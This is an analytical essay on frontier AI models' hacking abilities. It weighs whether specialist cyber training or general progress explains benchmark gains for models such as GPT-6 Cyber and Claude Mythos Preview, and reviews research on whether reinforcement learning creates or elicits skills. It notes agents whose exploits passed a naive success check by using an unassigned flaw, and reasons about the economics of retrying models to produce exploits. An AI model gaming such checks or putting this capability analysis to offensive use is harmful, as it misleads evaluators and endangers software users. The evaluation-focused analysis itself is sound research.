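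OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while keeping to the limits that researchers set. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) calls it a version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model. That fits the pattern of the two earlier specialists, so GPT-6 Cyber and Astra likely share a base model. But "a version of" and "built on" could also describe a model that had continued pretraining on security text, as XekRung did.

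On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1 per cent and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent. OpenAI reported a score of 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the general model. About 10 of the 16 points between the two Cyber models were therefore already present in the general model, so specialisation accounts for at most six. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a slightly larger gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra on a new test of attacking websites, where GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 per cent of the vulnerabilities and Astra 32 per cent.

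The general models also improved a lot between generations. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The scores aren't enough to tell whether the improvement came from a new base model, better post-training or both. Because general models can improve this much, a specialist can inherit most of its skill from the general model it is built on.

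ExploitGym scores are safe to compare only when they were published together. GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1 per cent in November is lower than the 39.5 per cent that OpenAI had earlier reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber. A change in the tasks, the time allowed or the scaffold is at least as likely an explanation as a worse model.

### Skill and willingness

General models often refuse to help with hacking, and tests count a refusal as a failure. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to refuse less. eSecurity Planet reports that it completed 95 per cent of the advanced cyber requests in a test, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue, the more restricted of the programme's two access tiers. This nearly 50-fold difference mostly reflects fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

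A benchmark score mixes the two:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks

If Astra were exactly as skilled as GPT-6 Cyber, it would succeed on 48.5 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks it attempted, but refusing about one task in eight would lower its score to 42.4 per cent. On the website test, Astra would have to refuse about one task in five to account for the gap. For GPT-5.5 and its specialist version, a refusal rate of about a third would explain the whole gap on ExploitGym.

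The most extreme case is RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. According to ETV Bharat, Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, because it couldn't get an exploit to work remotely. A single failure at that score implies a test of about 20 tasks. The result shows that GPT-6 Cyber can do this work, but not whether Astra could have done it too.

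Refusals are unlikely to explain all of GPT-6 Cyber's lead over Astra in OpenAI's tests. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber also outperformed Astra on most of the tasks Astra attempted. This comparison is imperfect too, because the tasks a model attempts may differ in difficulty from those it refuses. In outside testing, the two models tied. This would be expected if GPT-6 Cyber's lead came largely from refusing fewer tasks, but a small difference in skill could also disappear in a test where both models solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones.

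The cleanest fix is to test the general model with its refusals switched off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Testing both the specialist and its general counterpart this way on the same range would separate skill from willingness far better than most published comparisons do.

### Linux and Firefox

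OpenAI's most striking result comes from a group of AI agents that it set to work in October 2026 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run of the system exploited 948 vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user become administrator. PrivEsc-LLM also performed privilege escalation, but it looked for badly configured machines, while OpenAI's agents had to find mistakes in the kernel's code.

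The agents worked in stages, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The first agents chose the parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7 per cent of the code. Other agents read those parts and within 12 hours reported 2,308 possible flaws. A third group tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724. The final agents wrote 1,169 working exploits, which covered 948 distinct vulnerabilities because some used the same flaw. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown.

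In an early OpenAI run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but 20 of the exploits gained administrator privileges through a different flaw from the one assigned. An automatic check for administrator privileges would have passed all 200. OpenAI then added a check that each exploit used the intended flaw.

GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 vulnerabilities with the same testing system in July, so the newer model's total is 5.7 times as large. But the July run cost $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, and the October run cost $1.21 million. Each exploited vulnerability cost about $3,100 in July and $1,280 in October, so the newer model exploited 2.4 times as many per dollar. If additional spending brings diminishing returns because the easiest vulnerabilities are found first, this figure understates the improvement.

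Neither ratio measures the effect of post-training on a fixed base model. Sol is a generation older than GPT-6 Cyber, so the comparison combines the specialist training with everything else that changed between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and with any difference in refusals. The Linux kernel also changed between tests, because OpenAI used the latest version when it could and maintainers had been fixing flaws in the meantime. A run with Astra at the same budget would be far more informative than one with Sol.

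The Firefox result has a similar gap because there is no matching search by Astra. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. Firefox was a hard target by then because Mozilla had already searched it with several generations of frontier models, including Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Cyber evidently found flaws that those searches had missed, but a search also finds more when it runs for longer or looks in different places.

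### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview compare two checkpoints of one model rather than different products. AISI ran both on The Last Ones, a cyber range in which a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI describes the simulated target as a "small, weakly defended network" in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in three of ten runs, and the later one in six of ten.

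Two checkpoints of one model would normally share a base, so the doubling appears to come from post-training alone. Anthropic has described the model's post-training as "substantial", but that doesn't show what training took place between these two checkpoints. It may have included cyber environments, or only general coding and tool use.

Ten runs of each checkpoint are also too few to establish that the success rate improved. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 11 to 60 per cent for the earlier checkpoint and 31 to 83 per cent for the later one. If both had the same true success rate, chance alone would split nine successes in 20 runs at least as unevenly as three and six about 37 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent, AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each checkpoint.

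If the improvement is real, the underlying change could be small. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, and the model could not retry a failed step, completing the attack 30 per cent of the time would require a 96.3 per cent success rate at each step. Completing it 60 per cent of the time would require 98.4 per cent. An increase of about two percentage points in reliability per step would therefore double the number of complete attacks. Counting the steps completed in each run measures such progress better than counting finished attacks, because it records how far each run got as well as whether it finished.

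A range can also be too easy to show which model is better. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Since neither Astra model failed, the success rates can't show whether the later one is better. GPT-6.2 Astra did cost less, at a median of $168 per success compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A configuration error had also made the range easier than designed by giving the models more access to the internal network than AISI intended.

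### What each comparison holds fixed

Percentage points are an awkward way to compare these gains, because moving from 90 to 95 per cent halves the failures, while moving from 50 to 55 per cent cuts them by only a tenth. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) account for this. PrivEsc-LLM's starting model succeeded 49 times and failed 71 times, giving odds of 0.69. After training, it succeeded 112 times and failed 8 times, giving odds of 14, about 20 times higher.

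| Comparison | Scores | Odds multiplied by | Held fixed | What else could explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B and PrivEsc-LLM | 40.8%, 93.3% | 20 | Original weights, tools, prompt, rounds and runs | Learning the scaffold's commands |
| Cisco's two models, threat questions | 65.0%, 69.1% | 1.2 | Base model and questions | Longer reasoning, sampling settings |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, ExploitGym | 25.95%, 39.5% | 1.9 | Underlying model | Refusals |
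| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, ExploitGym | 42.4%, 48.5% | 1.3 | Underlying model, probably | Refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, website attacks | 32%, 40.3% | 1.4 | Underlying model, probably | Refusals |
| Two Mythos Preview checkpoints, The Last Ones | 30%, 60% | 3.5 | Range and number of runs | Chance |

Using odds doesn't correct for differences in the tests' difficulty or breadth, so the multipliers are only a rough guide. Still, focused training greatly improved a small model on a small set of tasks, while the specialist versions of frontier models clearly gained much less over their general counterparts.

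The frontier gains understandably look modest, because a general frontier model has already had extensive post-training, which may have included coding and perhaps cyber environments. The gap between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber therefore measures only the last, specialist part of post-training. Measuring the whole effect would require testing the raw base model, which would be hard to do fairly because a base model may not follow instructions or use a scaffold at all.

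The number of attempts and the scaffold could matter as much as the training. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 52.5 to 92.5 per cent when given more rounds, a larger gain than any of the specialist gains in the table. A developer could produce a gap of the size OpenAI reports by giving the specialist a modestly larger budget. A fair test would give both models the same budget and repeat the comparison at several budgets, in case one model is merely faster.

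### From a small model to a large one

PrivEsc-LLM shows that post-training can cheaply produce a large gain in one cyber skill, but its figures don't apply to a frontier model because of several features of the experiment.

Most of the small model's gain came from worked examples supplied by a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which could already solve 99.2 per cent of the test. A developer training the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to supply examples. It can use human experts or select its own models' successful attempts, but it must rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which requires the model to succeed sometimes already.

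The starting score also left plenty of room to improve. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 solved every run without the special training, so the same training could not have raised its score on this test. A frontier developer has to find harder tasks, which take longer to attempt and are harder to check.

The model solved every run on the kinds of weakness it had practised, but two in ten on the kind it had not. A full intrusion needs many skills, and improving one may achieve little while the others remain weak. For example, if an attack has ten steps and a model completes each of nine 70 per cent of the time, raising its success rate on the remaining step, privilege escalation, from 41 to 93 per cent lifts its chance of completing the whole attack from 1.7 to 3.8 per cent.

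The same arithmetic can favour a large model, because a narrow gain helps most when the model is already good at everything else. If it already completes each of the other nine steps 95 per cent of the time, the same improvement raises its success rate on the whole attack from 26 to 59 per cent. Large models may also generalise further from their training because they know more to begin with, as Gemma's perfect score on the Docker machine suggests. Small experiments could therefore understate the effect of specialist training on a frontier model as easily as they overstate it, and only tests on the frontier model itself can show which.

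## Does post-training create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Training on worked examples from a stronger model can teach it solutions it would almost never have found by itself. The distinction is less clear on long tasks, because small improvements at each step can let the model complete tasks it almost never completed before. The evidence comes from mathematics, programming, puzzles and document searches, so it applies to hacking only by analogy.

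### Two positions and a test to separate them

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it already can, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or training. On the elicitation view, reinforcement learning takes solutions that the starting model produces occasionally and makes them common. The rival view is acquisition, in which the model learns to produce solutions that it would practically never have produced before. The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*.

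Researchers usually test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and counting the problems it solves at least once. The score, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a problem the model has probability p of solving on each of k independent attempts.

A model that succeeds on 0.5 per cent of attempts has about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.995²⁵⁶), a measure called pass@256. If training raises its success rate to 50 per cent, the model becomes 100 times better on a single attempt, but with 2,000 attempts both versions almost always succeed at least once. If the starting model's success rate had been zero, no number of attempts would have closed the gap. The two models' scores should therefore converge as the number of attempts, k, grows if training elicits an existing ability, but the trained model should stay ahead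 if it has acquired a new one.

An average score on single attempts can't distinguish a model that solves every problem a tenth of the time from one that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both would score 10 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the first model would solve nearly all of them, while the second would still solve a tenth.

### Better on one attempt, no better on 256

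Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of their models had between 7 and 32 billion weights. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
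|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts each, the final model solved about 43 fewer problems than the starting model. The loss came mostly from the later training steps. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms at 256 attempts, three scored slightly higher than the starting model and three slightly lower. The evidence that training brings no real gain at 256 attempts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes a decline.

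The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their starting models. On AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. On a sample of about 50 programming problems, a different starting model solved 23, and its trained version solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

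Coverage can shrink because training that makes one approach more likely makes others less likely, including some that were the model's only way to solve a different problem. Yue and colleagues tried to restore variety by making the trained model's choices more random. This helped slightly, but coverage remained below the starting model's, so lost variety is only part of the explanation.

Lucky guesses could also have helped the starting model. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved. At least one correct answer had sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems from a school mathematics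 set, and for five of six from AIME, leaving out one unclear case.

Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, and so are most hacking tests, since a model can't guess a long secret flag. A faulty check is a bigger danger than a lucky guess. If a check wrongly accepts 1 per cent of failed attempts, a model with no relevant skill has a 92 per cent chance of passing at least once in 256 attempts. Comparing models over many attempts therefore requires a much stricter check than comparing them on single attempts.

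### Does longer training change the answer?

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond what its starting version could do. Mingjie Liu and colleagues claimed in 2025 that it does, using a training recipe called ProRL. Their method penalises the model for drifting from a reference version, but periodically resets the reference so that the model can keep changing. It also includes measures to keep the model's attempts varied, because a model that always tries the same approach can't discover a better one. They argue that reinforcement learning expands a model's range except in fields where the starting model was already well trained.

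Wu and colleagues, including Liu and three other ProRL authors, later tested two ProRL models against their starting model. They used 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and other subjects, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Both models solved another 2,388.

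Some turnover is inevitable even without training. If a model has a success rate of one in 256 on a question and makes two separate sets of 256 attempts, nearly half the time only one set will contain a correct answer. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, but here losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

The results differed greatly between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier ProRL model solved 96 per cent of questions on one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, the ProRL model solved 28 per cent on one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model solved 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

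Of the 48 questions the model gained, 39 were outside mathematics, which gives some support to Liu and colleagues' claim about less practised fields. But it also lost 113 questions outside mathematics. The model it was trained from may have had unusually broad abilities, because it had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

Even solutions that look new may not be, because a claim that training created a skill depends on how many attempts were made. A model that fails all 256 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If training raised a success rate from 0.01 to 5 per cent, the starting model would have a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, while the trained model would almost certainly succeed, so the skill would look new. With 20,000 attempts,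 the starting model's chance would rise to 86 per cent, and the same skill would look elicited.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the order of training matters too. The researchers pretrained a model with one billion weights and applied reinforcement learning at several points during pretraining. When they applied it directly, the model solved more school mathematics problems, both with one attempt and with 32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised its score on one attempt but lowered it on 32. They conclude that fine-tuning narrows the model's range. That can't be the full explanation, since Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had no separate fine-tuning stage and still failed to gain coverage. Thirty-two attempts are also too few to distinguish a new solution from one the model could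 already produce, but only rarely.

### What a model needs to be shown

If reinforcement learning only selects among existing approaches, a model that lacks an approach should stop improving. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested this with arithmetic puzzles written in made-up symbols. Some puzzles asked for the result of several operations on a given number, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. The researchers fine-tuned one model to work only forwards, one only backwards and one both ways, then trained all three with reinforcement learning on longer puzzles.

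After fine-tuning, each model solved about 80 per cent of short puzzles. Reinforcement learning then raised the model with both methods to at least 95 per cent on longer puzzles, mainly because it learned which method suited which puzzle. The forward model levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward model at about 50 per cent, and neither learned the method it lacked. The models were small and the task was artificial, but the experiment controlled the available methods far more tightly than a test on a commercial model could.

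Training on examples from a stronger model can add abilities that the starting model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its starting model, even when both had many attempts per problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from surprisingly few examples. The researchers gave each model 256 attempts at its training problems, chose 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, and had a stronger model write solutions. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 (the share of problems solved within 256 attempts) rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. With reinforcement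 learning alone, it fell by 0.5 points.

This is relevant to PrivEsc-LLM, the small model trained to take over practice Linux machines. Most of its gain came from imitating DeepSeek V4 Flash, so it may have learned some methods it could not have discovered alone. The starting model's average score of 41 per cent isn't enough to tell, but a test with hundreds of attempts on each machine would show which weaknesses it could already exploit.

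### Tasks with many steps

In most of these experiments, the model gives one answer without being able to act and see the result, but a hacking agent chooses each command based on what earlier ones revealed. Extra attempts don't make up for a lack of such steps. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up the director's name and then search for that person. An agent allowed only one search per attempt can't do both.

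In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of search rounds per attempt. They tested a model with seven billion weights on 100 questions like the one about the director. With 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, it solved 77 before reinforcement learning and 81 afterwards, gaining five questions and losing one. Its single-attempt score fell slightly, from 36.3 per cent before training to 33.5 per cent after. These results reverse the pattern Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues take them as evidence that training expanded what the agent could do.

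The evidence is thin. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 per cent of the time. On mathematics questions not used in training, the model gained three and lost three, which indicates the background noise. An easier group of search questions also had five gains and one loss. Together, the two search groups had ten gains and two losses. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time, but all of these results come from one small model.

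Zhai and colleagues also found that the trained model became better at drawing the right answer from its search results, but did not follow longer chains of searches than before. They attribute the gain to more frequent use of strategies that the starting model already had. If they are right, the starting model might have solved the five extra questions with many more attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper, makes a better case that post-training creates new abilities, because improving the individual steps can produce complete solutions that were absent before. Suppose a task has eight independent steps, and a model completes each one 30 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 15,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the whole task 43 per cent of the time,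 which in practice is a new ability, even though training only brought out its existing ability to do each step.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on separate skills often improved those skills without reliably improving performance on tasks that combined them. Training on the combined tasks also exposes a model to the interactions between skills. But a model needs the separate skills first, according to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025). In one experiment, a small Llama model learned the separate skills by fine-tuning and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9 per cent on a test of the combined skill, compared with 10.5 per cent for a model fine-tuned directly on combined examples.

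Recombination has limits. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The models learned to combine skills in ways they had almost never managed before, but still failed almost completely when the objects moved in a qualitatively new way. Two 2026 surveys still disagree. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* says that training leaves the starting model's limits largely intact, while *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that new behaviour is most likely near the edge of what a model can already do.

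### Rare hacking skills are already useful

For an attacker, the cost of repeated attempts often matters more than whether training created an ability or made a rare one more reliable. Someone looking for a flaw in widely used software can run a copy privately, let a model attack it hundreds of times and keep whatever works. With a 0.5 per cent success rate, the first working exploit would take 200 attempts on average, or $200 at $1 an attempt. Training that raises the rate to 50 per cent cuts the average cost to $2, but the model could already produce a working exploit before that training.

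Long attacks can become practical in the same way if the attacker can check and retry each step. In the eight-step example, a model that restarted after every failure would need about 15,000 attempts. A model that could save its progress and repeat only the failed step would need about 27 tries across all eight steps. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel similarly divided the work into checked stages.

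Reliability matters much more against a live target. Failed attempts can alert defenders, lock accounts or crash the system, so an attacker may get only one or two chances. A rise in the success rate from 0.5 to 50 per cent could then turn an impractical attack into a serious threat, even if training added no new ability. For example, the earlier of the two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints had already completed a full simulated attack in three of ten runs, so any real improvement in the later one made an existing ability more reliable.

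### Rare successes make gains easier to predict

A developer can look for rare successes before training begins. Bansal and colleagues found that models that solved more problems in repeated attempts before reinforcement learning generally solved more after it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a numerical forecast for a toy game in which a player usually opens a chest with a key but should switch to a hammer if the key keeps failing. The researchers trained small models that rarely made this switch and asked which would learn it.

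The best predictor was the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. If p is the chance that one attempt does so and each group contains N attempts, this is

expected successful groups = number of groups × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

Across 400 training runs, those with about 35 successful groups had a 50% chance of learning the switch. The chance was about 10% with 10 successful groups and 90% with 80. When the switch was very rare, none of 90 runs learned it with the original amount of training. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly the number the formula predicted. A skill that a model seems unable to learn may therefore only require more training.

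The threshold of 35 won't apply to a frontier model, because it changed with the learning rate and model size even in the toy game. But a developer could estimate its own threshold from earlier training runs. If a model succeeds at a hacking task 0.1 per cent of the time and makes attempts in groups of eight, it would take about 4,400 groups to get 35 with at least one success. The developer should also count successes across related tasks. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model learned a general habit of switching tools from some types of obstacle and applied it to another type where it had never tried the alternative tool during training.

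Measuring rare successes can be expensive. If a model succeeds in 0.1 per cent of attempts, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. That is affordable for short puzzles. But GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the AI Security Institute's hardest range cost roughly $170 each, and at that price 3,000 attempts at a single task would cost about half a million dollars.

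When post-training creates a new ability, developers have no earlier successes by the starting model to count. If the model learns the missing method from a stronger model's examples, tests on the starting model can't reveal it, though tests after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning might. If the ability comes from combining steps, developers can test each step separately, but they can't tell from good scores whether the model will learn to combine them.

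## Was Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill trained for or a by-product?

Mythos Preview's hacking skill was probably partly trained for and partly a by-product, though Anthropic has published too little about the model's training to settle the question. Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model with no specific cyber training, could write working browser exploits about half the time, so general improvements evidently contribute a lot. But Opus 5 matched Anthropic's best model only at finding flaws, and fell well short of it at exploiting them. Cyber training is one likely reason for that gap, and model size is another.

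### What Anthropic measured

The best-known result concerns the Firefox browser. In March 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws the model had helped find. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview. In 29 more attempts, the model took control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but did not run its own code.

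The two tests differed. In March, Anthropic asked for an exploit of each flaw, and a successful exploit had to read and write a file on the target. Anthropic then turned the task into a formal evaluation, which gave the model crashes in 50 categories and five attempts starting from each, for 250 in all. The model could choose whichever crash looked most promising, and it had to read a secret and copy it to another directory. Both tests used Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, without the sandbox that would confine an attacker in the real browser.

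Comparing the two models on the formal evaluation is fairer. According to *Firefox 147*, notes by hugobowne on the system card's charts, Mythos Preview made at least partial progress in 84 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 15.2 per cent. The first figure matches the published counts of 181 and 29, which total 210 of 250 attempts. Opus 4.6's successes were presumably almost all partial, because Carlini and colleagues put its success rate at writing exploits unaided near zero.

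Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed the crashes caused by those two, Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85.2 per cent of attempts, but its rate of full exploits fell from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent. The 181 exploits therefore mostly reflect an ability to recognise two exploitable flaws and use them reliably.

Anthropic's test on open-source software is much larger. The model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where programs accept outside input, across about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused some 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers, one in the third and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the lowest two, a little over twice as many, and a handful in the third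 and fourth. It also reached the top tier, taking complete control of ten fully patched programs.

Two outside benchmarks confirmed the jump in exploit writing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview was able to run its own code by exploiting 21 of them. No other model did so with any of the flaws using the standard scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both tests, but ExploitBench's designers checked the results.

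Memory can't explain much of Mythos Preview's hacking skill, because the model found and exploited zero-days, for which no instructions existed. It did refer to published exploit instructions in a few tests on old Linux flaws.

### Anthropic's explanation

Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements that help a model fix flaws also help it exploit them.

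The way the model searches for flaws makes it plausible that its hacking skill was a by-product. Anthropic gives it a program's source code, a working copy in an isolated container, and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and adds debugging code when the result is unclear. A programmer tracking down an ordinary bug does much the same. Writing the exploit takes more specialised knowledge, but Carlini and colleagues describe it as a mostly mechanical process of chaining well-understood techniques. A model could learn the techniques from text during pretraining, and long coding tasks could train it to persist in combining them.

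Earlier Claude models had also been improving quickly. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) noted in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that Claude's success rate on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, had doubled in four months. Either steady general progress or a growing amount of cyber training would produce such a trend.

Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out training on related cyber tasks. "These capabilities" refers to finding and exploiting serious flaws, so the statement could be true even if the model had practised repairing flaws or reproducing crashes. The word "explicitly" also allows for training that built the skills indirectly. The system card lists public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, and it neither mentions cyber environments nor rules them out. Anthropic credits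 the model's unusually large general gains to specific advances by its human researchers but keeps the details private.

Anthropic's job advert *Research Engineer*, online by January 2026, recruits for a "Cybersecurity RL" team that builds reinforcement learning environments and whose work goes into "production training runs". The team's stated purpose is defensive, including secure coding and fixing vulnerabilities. It belongs to a larger group that, according to the advert, has contributed to every Claude release.

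Anthropic was therefore building cyber environments before it made Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February. The advert doesn't show that it used them to train Mythos Preview. If it did, Anthropic's statement could still be accurate, and exploit writing would be a by-product of defensive cyber training as well as of coding. Defensive work and exploit writing overlap a good deal, because someone testing a repair usually has to trigger the flaw first, which is also the first stage of exploiting it.

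### The case for targeted training

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who works on post-training, offered a rival explanation soon after the announcement. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyber attack and defence, and that this produced most of the jump. He calls the idea highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

In his account, a bigger pretraining run brought broad but modest gains, and more training on coding agents brought strong gains in software engineering. Many new cyber environments then brought the dramatic gains in hacking.

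He argues first that the task is almost ideal for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because practice targets are plentiful and success is easy to check. Anthropic also already had most of what it needed. It trained its coding agents in isolated machines that could host cyber tasks, and its safety tests had given it experience with hacking environments that it could convert for training. Earlier models' coding skills would have produced the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs to get started.

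These arguments show that Anthropic could easily have trained the model this way, but not that it did. The job advert, which Millidge doesn't mention, is stronger evidence because it describes a team doing this kind of work. Xiaomi later added cyber tasks to its coding runs using much the same software, which also supports Millidge's view that the method is practical.

His remaining argument is that a sudden spike in one skill usually comes from targeted data and environments, as happened earlier with mathematics competitions and software engineering. Mythos Preview appeared to him to have improved hugely at cyber tasks, substantially at coding and less at most other things.

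### How uneven were the gains?

Benchmark scores partly support Millidge's description. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a 2026 post on Hugging Face's forum, lists results for five general and cyber benchmarks. The table adds the two exploit tests and compares the models by their odds of success, because a gain of ten percentage points means more from 85 per cent than from 50.

| Test | Skill | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
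|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91.3% | 94.6% | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 65.4% | 82.0% | 2.4 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws | 66.6% | 83.1% | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Long software tasks | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 |
| ExploitGym | Writing exploits | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success | Writing exploits | 15.2% | 84.0% | 29 |

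Mythos Preview improved no more at reproducing known flaws than at ordinary programming, as one would expect from Anthropic's account. Only its improvement at writing exploits stands out, so any special explanation has to account for that rather than for cyber skill in general.

Targeted training could explain this, but so could the length of the task. An exploit requires a chain of successes, so a moderate improvement at every stage can greatly increase the number of finished exploits. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made progress inside the JavaScript engine's own sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of it.

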